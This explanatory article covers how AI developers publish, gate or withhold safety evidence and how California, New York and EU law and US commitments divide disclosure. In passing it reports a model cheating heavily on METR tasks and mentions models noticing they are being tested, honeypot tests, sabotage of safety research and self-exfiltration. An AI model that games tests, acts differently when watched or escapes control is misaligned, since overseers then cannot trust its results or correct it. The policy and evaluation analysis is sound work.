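# Staged release of technical evidence about AI systems: public bundles, gated tiers and admitted reviewers

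## What a staged release is and who reads each part

In a staged release of technical evidence, a developer supports a claim about an AI system by publishing part of the evidence, showing another part to selected outsiders and keeping the rest private. Most of these claims are about danger, for example that a model gives a novice no real help towards a biological weapon, or that it cannot carry out AI research on its own. *Technical evidence* means whatever supports such a claim: test prompts, scoring rules, transcripts, code, data, weights (the numbers a model learns in training), logs and internal reports.

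### One release and the terms it needs

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna. Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card, with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three models reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. That threshold comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, which has a High level and a Critical level above it.

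OpenAI published the test results behind the claim. One test gave the models 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In another, the models had to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip. These results belong to the *public bundle*, the set of documents, code and data about a system that anyone may read.

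Under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI showed METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, more than the public saw. METR received the final model, a "railfree" version with fewer safety restrictions, the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), answers to a questionnaire about risk, and information about incidents inside the company. This is *gated evidence*, which a developer shows only to people it has admitted under stated conditions. METR is an *admitted reviewer* in this case.

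METR needed the extra material. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of software task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR trusted none of these numbers, so it relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's own claim was about High, a lower threshold, so METR's conclusion supports a weaker claim than the one in the card. A reader who knows only that METR tested the model could easily miss this difference.

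OpenAI wrote very little about training. It said the data include public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide. Stanford CRFM, a research center that scores developers on openness, examined nearly the same wording in the card for an earlier model, o3. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* describes the exact methods of acquiring data as "unclearly stated". METR lists no training data among the materials it received. As far as an outsider can tell, the details of GPT-5.6's training data are *withheld evidence*, meaning evidence that no outside reviewer sees.

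The parts of a single test can have different readers. OpenAI publishes scores on a set of biology questions it built with the firm Gryphon Scientific, but has not published the questions. It does not say in the GPT-5.6 card that it showed test questions to outsiders, though it had shown comparable material the year before. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI ran experiments in malicious fine-tuning, which means training a model further to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what an attacker could get out of it. METR (2025) and other reviewers received a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training tasks, and transcripts of tests on an older model, o4-mini, but not the pass marks. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but not what they were or how it had arrived at them.

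Developers also split single documents by *redaction*, which means removing passages before others receive the document. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) summarized the public version's redactions in its review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a different Anthropic report, mentions five passages that the reviewers had read and the public had not. Readers cannot judge whether a redacted passage matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, therefore states that, except where the reviewers noted otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions.

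An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An *audit* is an independent examination of a developer's claims or conduct against stated criteria, and it may include evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly the same distinction, but it uses "evaluation" for the study of companies as well as models, and it reserves "frontier AI auditing" for work with deep access to non-public information. METR's work on GPT-5.6 was an evaluation with some additions, and METR warned readers not to take it for formal oversight. For gpt-oss, METR read OpenAI's methods and sent back 17 recommendations. OpenAI calls this a methodology review, and it was neither an evaluation nor a full audit. The terms are still used loosely, and Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no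 standard exists for a rigorous audit.

### The readers

The public, which here includes customers, investors, insurers and most policymakers, reads only the public bundle. Few can rerun a test, so they need a clear claim that states which version of the model was tested and which safeguards were switched on. Brundage and colleagues complain that public material rarely gives these conditions in enough detail, or lets anyone see whether a developer softened or left out bad results. It helps when the outside tester also publishes. OpenAI's summary of the capability tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, consists mostly of benchmark scores and a judgment about how much the model could help various users. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds that the model refused only 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers, which rely on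 filters around the model as well as training, refuse more than 90 percent.

Peer reviewers, the researchers who judge a paper for a journal or conference, need enough detail about the method to find mistakes, and ideally the data and code to repeat the experiment. They usually see little beyond what the authors mean to publish, so a cautious author can face a choice between withholding material and getting the paper accepted. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, describes a team that decides it would be irresponsible to publish its training data and then loses its place at a conference that requires all data to be public.

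Contracted evaluators such as METR and SecureBio want versions of a model that the public never gets. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has given such groups early versions, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, access to the chain of thought. It offers to pay them, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. A methodology reviewer needs transcripts, task descriptions and somebody to question. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors need "access to people, primarily". METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the report with the five missing passages, and received answers. Some outside evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, now work on a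 developer's premises or inside its systems for a period.

Government testers include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They need the model early enough for developers to act on their findings, and Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the two bodies found and developers fixed before release. The UK institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated cyberattacks before launch. In one of these, a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network, the model succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The institute also looked for signs that the model would sabotage safety research. OpenAI cautions against relying on the comparison with older models in that test, because the institute could read the full chain of thought only for the new one.

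A regulator wants to know whether a company has done what the law requires. The regulator can seldom determine that from a test score but may be able to from the company's internal records, some of which would be unsafe to publish.

Directors can stop a release, so a company's board has the strongest case for reading everything. Brundage and colleagues would send full audit reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and summarized or redacted versions to everyone else. But even with the full text, directors lack a second opinion if they read only what their own staff wrote. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The commentator thezvi (2026) noted with some disapproval in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

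### Access to a model and access to its evidence

Who may use a model and who may see the evidence about it are separate decisions. At the US government's request, OpenAI began the launch of GPT-5.6 with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. Access to the model was staged, but the public could read a system card before it could use the model.

With gpt-oss-120b, the positions were reversed. OpenAI published the weights, so anyone could download, run and retrain the model, but it did not publish its danger thresholds. Open weights are very useful to independent researchers, who can run new tests on them without asking permission, but researchers cannot learn from them what score OpenAI would have counted as too high. In the more familiar case, a company sells access to a model to anyone with a credit card but keeps the training data and many of the test questions private.

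A company can also publish evidence about a model that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models, including one identified only as Model 2.

The two kinds of access affect each other, because wide use of a model produces evidence, at least about harms that people notice. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

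### Origins

The oldest model for staged release is coordinated disclosure in computer security. A researcher who finds a software flaw normally tells the company or community that maintains the software before telling the public, so that they can fix it first. The Partnership on AI explains that AI research cannot simply copy this model because it has no equivalent of the software maintainer. Nobody in particular is responsible, for example, for the fact that realistic fake video fools the human eye. Researchers could warn those who work on detecting fakes, but somebody would then have to decide who qualifies. Coordinated disclosure also normally ends in publication, whereas gated evidence about an AI system often has no date set for its public release.

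OpenAI brought staged release to wide attention with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February 2019 the company published a paper and a small version of the model. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and training code, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, gave some research partners earlier access, and released the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics thought the danger was exaggerated and objected that other researchers could not check the results. Although OpenAI was staging the release of a model, the second objection was about evidence, because the scores were public from the first day but outsiders could not reproduce them on the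 full model.

The Partnership on AI then tried to turn such one-off decisions into publication norms. Its white paper makes six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It uses *staged release* to mean releasing less sophisticated versions first, so that researchers can watch what happens before they release more advanced ones. A researcher might also delay publication until safeguards exist, announce a date in advance, or wait for an outside event, such as another group coming close to the same result. The Partnership on AI also suggests sharing work only with trusted groups or with people who ask for access, the suggestion closest to what developers now do with gated evidence. It expects these strategies to make misuse harder and delay it, but not to prevent it permanently.

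### Misuse, rivals and unchecked claims

Full publication has drawbacks. Test prompts about weapons, or the details of a safeguard, are useful to the people the safeguard is meant to stop, and companies already hold back details of how they expect attackers to use models for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Competitors read system cards too. Published test questions also become less reliable, because they end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. For this reason, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes every result but keeps its questions private.

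But if nobody outside can check a claim, they have to take the developer's word for it, and the developer has commercial reasons to want the answer "below the threshold". The Partnership on AI foresaw that a company might present an overly restrictive release policy as responsible when its aim is to protect intellectual property, which is hard to detect from outside.

The argument from misuse looks weak as a reason for keeping the gpt-oss thresholds secret. It is not obvious how a pass mark on a biology test would help anyone build a weapon, and without the mark outsiders cannot tell whether a score is reassuring. METR asked for clear criteria, raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper, and rated OpenAI's answer as partial. METR conceded that fixed thresholds are awkward when developers keep adding new tests, and proposed that developers share updated thresholds with the public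 or outside reviewers before each round of testing. OpenAI prints an "indicative threshold" beside several biology scores in the GPT-5.6 card, so publishing some thresholds is evidently possible. The final decision under the Preparedness Framework remains a holistic judgment, which readers could not reproduce from a list of pass marks.

Gated access is the usual compromise. Experts can examine material that should not be public, but everyone else has to rely on a few reviewers who depend on the developer for that access. When METR assessed GPT-5.6, OpenAI had the legal right to stop it from publishing any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reports that it changed no conclusion as a result of OpenAI's review.

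## What the law requires to be published, and what goes only to authorities

OpenAI and METR settled by contract what METR could read and publish about GPT-5.6, but the law requires other disclosures. The most important laws for large American developers are a California statute, a New York statute that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union's AI Act. The federal government has added voluntary commitments. Each of the three laws divides evidence between the public and an authority, though in the two American states the authority receives less than one might expect.

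### California

*California SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The act does not cover evidence about bias, privacy or ordinary unreliability.

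A large developer must publish two documents. The first is a framework that describes how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally, among other subjects. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The second is a transparency report, due by the day the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Much of the required content is trivial, such as a web address and the languages the model supports. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this information meets the reporting requirement.

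The word "summaries" is broad enough that a developer can comply without publishing any test prompts, transcripts or scoring rules. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the developer does not have to hire an outside evaluator either. As the statute is written, a developer could state that no outsider was involved and still comply.

Under the law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore give METR an early version without having to publish anything at that point. A model that only the company's own staff use never requires a transparency report.

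Developers may redact the documents they publish only when "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. A compliant note might read "two paragraphs on gaps in our monitoring, removed for cybersecurity". The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

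The developer does not have to send the redacted information to anyone. The attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, but the statute creates no routine inspection, so the full text may stay in the company's files until the five years end. The redaction rules apply only to material that a developer writes into a document and then removes. If a company never includes its pass marks or failed tests in the report, it has redacted nothing and does not have to explain their absence. A labeled redaction is more informative to readers than a summary that silently omits the same material, but the law unfortunately gives companies a reason to prefer the summary.

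Martinez (2025) raises a different problem for developers that build or test models with material licensed from other firms. Those licenses usually come with nondisclosure agreements, but a promise of confidentiality is not one of the listed grounds for redaction. The trade-secret ground covers only the developer's own secrets, so an outside evaluator's private question set would have to qualify under another ground. The developer can usually avoid the issue by not publishing the questions.

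The confidential part goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries, and both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. From January 2027 the office will publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents once a year, but the statute does not provide for a similar publication about the internal-use summaries.

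A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is small for a company of this size, but the rule gives readers some reason to trust the public summary even when nobody outside the company can see the evidence behind it.

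According to California's *SB 53*, an older state law requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post documentation about the data they used for training.

### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with text that closely follows California's law. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, requires the same two public documents, and has the same grounds for redaction and five-year retention period. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI.

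The differences are mostly in the confidential part. Confidential material goes to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one. Developers have 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. The office may pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, whereas California's statute provides for forwarding incident reports and employees' reports but has no such provision for the summaries. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

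The secrecy rule exempts internal-use reports "pursuant to section 1421" from the state's freedom of information law, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. The mismatch looks like a slip from adapting California's text. A requester would probably gain little from it, because the Act elsewhere requires a confidential channel for the summaries.

The most important difference may be the New York office's power to make rules. It can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would serve safety and transparency, so the state could demand more evidence without a new statute. SB 53 gives California's agency no comparable general power.

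### The European Union

The AI Act separates readers into more groups. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare three sets of information. Technical documentation, which covers training, testing and evaluation results, goes on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products, get information to help them understand what it can and cannot do. The public gets a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Article 53 thus entitles the public to some information about training data, which SB 53 and RAISE leave out, but not to test results.

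The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a way to comply, and matches the level of detail in documentation and reporting to the risk. It binds only companies that sign it, and others must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

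Signatories write a safety and security framework, and a model report for each model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) highlights three of the report's required parts: a description of how the company has used the model and expects to use it, a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk, and a description of all security measures. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the EU market, redacted only where national security law requires it. California's office gets far less. Signatories keep the supporting documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

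Publication is less certain, because signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove whatever would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that draws on the Code and SB 53, includes a commitment to publish summaries of both the framework and the model report. A company that follows the Code's wording strictly could argue for publishing less.

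Article 78 obliges the Commission and national authorities to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Under Article 91, the Commission may demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If this information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

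The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to provide information or model access. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### Washington's voluntary commitments

No federal statute sets comparable duties. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), though Trump called it morally binding. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Elon Musk signed for SpaceX under the name of its AI business, xAI.

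The accord describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks it, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe, since controls can work as designed and still be too weak. None of the four layers requires the auditor's report to be published or sent to the government, although the declaration says the layers will give the public confidence.

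The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies have now agreed to do. By December 31, 2026, each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a board committee meeting. No deadline requires the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor has read any logs.

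The government also has a framework for testing models before release. It stems from a June 2, 2026 executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). The order called for voluntary arrangements giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). In November, The Information reported that officials would not disclose information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Officials do influence releases, as the limited preview of GPT-5.6 showed, but outsiders cannot tell what evidence a participating company hands over or what happens to it.

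The regimes compare as follows in December 2026.

| Regime and status | What the public gets | Who gets more | Permitted cuts to the public version | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Framework; transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services: incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance; each cut described and justified | Unredacted information, five years |
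| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same two documents | Office in the Department of Financial Services: the same material, with incidents due in 72 hours | The same grounds and duty to explain | Unredacted information, five years |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Summary of training content | AI Office and national authorities: technical documentation on request; downstream providers: integration information | Trade secrets, within the limits of the official template | Up-to-date technical documentation |
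| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Summaries of framework and model report, where necessary for systemic risk | AI Office: both documents in full | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Supporting documentation, ten years |
| White House Accord, voluntary | Roadmap for technical controls | Board committee: internal and external auditors' reports | None specified | None specified |
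| Federal testing framework, voluntary | Terms not released | US government: early model access | Terms not released | Terms not released |

### One risk report under three laws

Large developers commonly use a new model for their own research before deciding whether to sell it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to let developers in this situation prepare one report that they could use in California, New York and the EU. The guide builds partly on the risk reports that Anthropic already publishes.

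The guide's report is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the internal use is acceptably safe. The developer has to show only that the model adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available systems. The argument covers the risk that the model misbehaves on its own initiative and the risk that an employee misuses or steals it. For each, the developer assesses means, motive and opportunity. Evidence of a model's motive could include logs of misbehavior during real work and "honeypot" tests, which give the model an apparently unmonitored chance to act against the company. For an employee, the evidence could include vetting procedures and records of security violations. A technical annex holds the prompts, scoring criteria and scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

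Delaney and colleagues propose that the developer update the report every quarter, or within 14 days if a new system or a serious incident undermines the earlier argument. The report should include the best counterarguments to its own conclusion and explain any missing category of evidence. Explaining missing evidence would close the gap SB 53 leaves between redaction and omission, at least for companies that choose to follow the proposal.

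In California, the developer in this example must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessment, but not the report itself or the annex with the prompts. It does not have to publish anything about this model because it has not deployed the model. The public can read only the framework's general account of internal-use risk. The five-year retention rule does not cover the report either, because it applies to passages cut from published documents and the report is not published.

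If the company releases the model in June, its transparency report must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, including the results of the March assessment if the framework counts it as one of them. If the company publishes the March report as part of this disclosure, it could remove the details of its access controls on cybersecurity grounds, with a note saying so, but it would have to keep the original passages.

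From January 2027, New York's office will receive much the same summary. The office could forward it to another agency and could, in principle, make a rule requiring more of the underlying report.

In the EU, the AI Act does not say explicitly whether it covers purely internal use, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on the Code, which defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself and requires protection against insiders and against models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The model report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop or oversee other models, but that report is due only when the model goes on the market. For the model in the example, the AI Office would probably see the full account in June, three months after internal use began. If the company never released the model, the AI Office might receive no model report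 at all, though it could still ask questions under Article 91, if the Act applies.

The guide describes all three regimes as requiring internal-use risk reports. This overstates the legal duties, because the American one is to summarize whatever assessment the company has made and the European one depends on a contested reading of the law. Delaney and colleagues do say that their recommendations go beyond the legal minimum in several respects. Sending the whole report to all three authorities is good practice, but a two-page summary may well satisfy California law.

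The guide also divides the report by reader. The part about model misbehavior is suitable for a public summary, with redactions for intellectual property and public safety. The part about insiders goes to regulators in a separate confidential annex, because publishing access rules and monitoring methods would help a malicious employee get around them. Delaney and colleagues add that developers should consider what a misbehaving AI system could learn from a published report. None of the statutes' redaction clauses explicitly mentions AI systems as readers.

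### Independent researchers

None of these regimes gives an independent researcher a right to see the evidence behind a developer's claims. In California and New York, a researcher can read what the company publishes and report a suspected safety incident to the state. The confidential reports are exempt from records requests in California and, leaving aside the cross-reference, in New York. RAISE rules out private lawsuits, and in California only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Someone who suspects that a summary misrepresents the tests can complain to the attorney general, but it is hard to find grounds for that suspicion in the summary alone.

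Outside researchers in Europe have several indirect routes to unpublished evidence. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and a scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. Under the Code, signatories also give some outside evaluators access to their most capable versions, including reasoning traces and versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. In each case someone else chooses the researcher, and the Code gives access to the model, not to the company's internal records. The EU's general law on access to documents lets any citizen or resident request what the Commission holds, but it has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, which a requester can overcome only by showing an overriding public interest. The AI Act has no equivalent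 of the vetted-researcher access to platform data in the EU's Digital Services Act.

The risk of misuse is a decent reason not to open the files to everyone who asks, and Delaney and colleagues note that companies rarely publish penetration tests for the same reason. The risk supports screening researchers and protecting certain passages, but it is a much weaker reason to keep secret whether a model failed a honeypot test.

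*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes an easier remedy, in which developers base public disclosures on the quarterly reports they already prepare, with sensitive passages removed. Outsiders would at least know what the company had told the state. They would still find it hard to confirm the report's accuracy without access to the internal models and the systems around them. METR's pilot with four companies provided such access, but it was voluntary. New York's office could try to require the public version by rule once the Act takes effect in January.

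## Deciding which evidence to publish, gate or withhold

The laws leave most decisions about what to publish, gate or withhold to the developer. A company subject to SB 53 must summarize its risk assessments and explain its redactions, but it decides whether to publish a set of test questions on its website, share it with a reviewer under a nondisclosure agreement or keep it internal. It may restrict evidence for five kinds of reasons. Publication could help someone cause harm (misuse), help someone steal the model or defeat its safeguards (security), reveal trade secrets, expose personal information (privacy), or spoil a test by letting later models learn the answers.

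Company policies cover most of this list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for cutting passages from its risk reports, and says there may be others. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the company to redact or summarize results "such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Neither passage mentions spoiled tests, though they are one of the better reasons for secrecy.

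Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares AI developers to drug companies, which keep their synthesis routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on adverse events. The public can examine the case for a drug without learning how to make it, and Navaie wants AI developers to decide what to publish and what to withhold in a similar way.

### Ten kinds of evidence

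Misuse and security are the main reasons for gating *weights*. Anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall a copy. They are also an expensive trade secret. Few claims require sharing the weights, because a reviewer can usually query the model without them, but readers need to know exactly which version the developer tested.

The risk in releasing *training code* is mostly that it exposes trade secrets. Whether an outsider needs the code depends on the claim being checked. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a training method cuts toxic outputs by 80 percent compared with the original model. To check it, an outsider needs the original model, the training configuration and the reward model, which scores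 answers during training. Developers almost never release the reward model. Training code matters much less for checking a claim that a finished model cannot do something.

Training data can raise problems of privacy, trade secrets and misuse all at once. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025): one for the public, one for trusted networks of experts and one for private disclosure to those responsible for the model's safety. It puts data that made a model better at biology in the private tier, citing misuse, proprietary concerns and "attention hazards", the danger of pointing people toward a harmful idea. A developer can still announce that it excluded virology papers from training. It can also publish how far its training data overlap with its test questions without revealing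 either. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the 2025 edition of a Stanford transparency index found that no major developer reported this overlap adequately.

*Test prompts* are gated because publishing them could enable misuse or spoil the test. The Frontier Model Forum wants a public report on a private benchmark to include one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. Readers can learn the format from one question, but little about how hard the test is.

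*Scoring rules* need to be split up because some parts are more sensitive than others. The grading key for a question about weapons contains the right answer, so it is as sensitive as the question. The risk of misuse is a weak reason to withhold a pass mark, as with gpt-oss, or a rule that three of five graders must agree.

The *test harness* is the software that runs the test, including any scaffolding. Techniques that improve a model's performance also help attackers, so the Frontier Model Forum reserves the details for trusted networks. It concedes that many experts would rather publish them. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the hours testers spent improving the model's performance, or their general approach. The hours matter because a low score after one afternoon's work is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

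*Transcripts* include the prompts and may contain dangerous answers. Those from real use may also contain personal information. A developer can publish excerpts, but because it chooses them, a reviewer should see a random sample. When transcripts of simulated attacks stay gated, Navaie would still require a public summary, the threat model (who might attack, and how), the limits on the testers and their criteria for success.

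*Raw reasoning* is commercially sensitive because a competitor could train a model on it. It can also contain hazardous material that the final answer leaves out. But a statement that the model is probably being tested may appear only there, which is a strong argument for showing raw reasoning to reviewers, as OpenAI did with METR.

*Incident logs* describe weaknesses that the company may not have fixed yet, and they name users and employees, so publishing them could harm both security and privacy. The Frontier Model Forum would keep a specific vulnerability private until the developer has patched it or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. The number and severity of incidents can usually be published sooner.

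The case for secrecy is weakest for *safety arguments*, which connect the test results to the conclusion. Some passages may need gating, such as a fully specified threat model, which the Frontier Model Forum would share only with trusted networks. But readers need the rest of the argument to know what the tests were supposed to establish.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) separates structural information, such as organization charts, from procedural, operational and technical information. Access to technical information, which includes logs, code and evaluations, gives the best assurance but creates the greatest security risk. Much the same is true of outside review, where the evidence that would settle a claim is often the hardest to publish.

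The Frontier Model Forum allows the tier to depend on the result. A developer might name the model it tested if the test found nothing worrying, but not if the test revealed an exploitable weakness. Some experts want more openness for "inability" claims, since a test that found no dangerous ability produces less sensitive detail to protect. This is reasonable in any single case, but over many releases the public would see detailed methods mainly for reassuring results, and could not tell whether developers tested as carefully in other cases. A developer can limit this bias by choosing the tier for its prompts, scoring rules and harness before it runs the test, and by letting the result change only how it treats specific vulnerabilities.

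### The three-tier scheme

In a May 2026 proposal written for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, Vishwarupe and three colleagues at Oxford tie the access tier for evidence to the strength of the claim it supports. They complain of an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential claims about AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 developers and could directly verify only 21 percent, about 13 claims, from the material released with them. In a pilot of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten the true share could be as high as 28 percent, though that would still be low.

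The rule would cover papers arguing that a highly capable general-purpose model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. Reporting a benchmark score alone would not count as such an argument. A model is in scope if its training used more than 10^25 operations, the European threshold. A smaller model is in scope if the paper reports any test of whether it can help with weapons of mass destruction, hack autonomously, replicate itself or deceive strategically, whatever the result. This prevents authors from avoiding the rule by training a small but dangerous model.

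For each claim, the authors first ask whether they can publish the evidence without raising the risk of misuse. If they can, they make it public. If they can't, they ask whether a qualified panel could review it in confidence. They gate the evidence if such a review is possible and withhold it otherwise.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors must provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
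| 1, Public | Publication does not materially raise misuse, security, privacy or legal risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or substitutes for them, the model version, and instructions for rerunning the test | Ordinary empirical conclusions at full strength |
| 2, Controlled | Publication would create material risk, but confidential review is feasible | Full access for a panel or approved auditors; for the public, a summary, reasons for the redactions and the reviewers' statement of scope | Strong conclusions with qualifications |
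| 3, Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public account of the claim, the reasons for the restriction and why neither of the other tiers would work | Context or description only |

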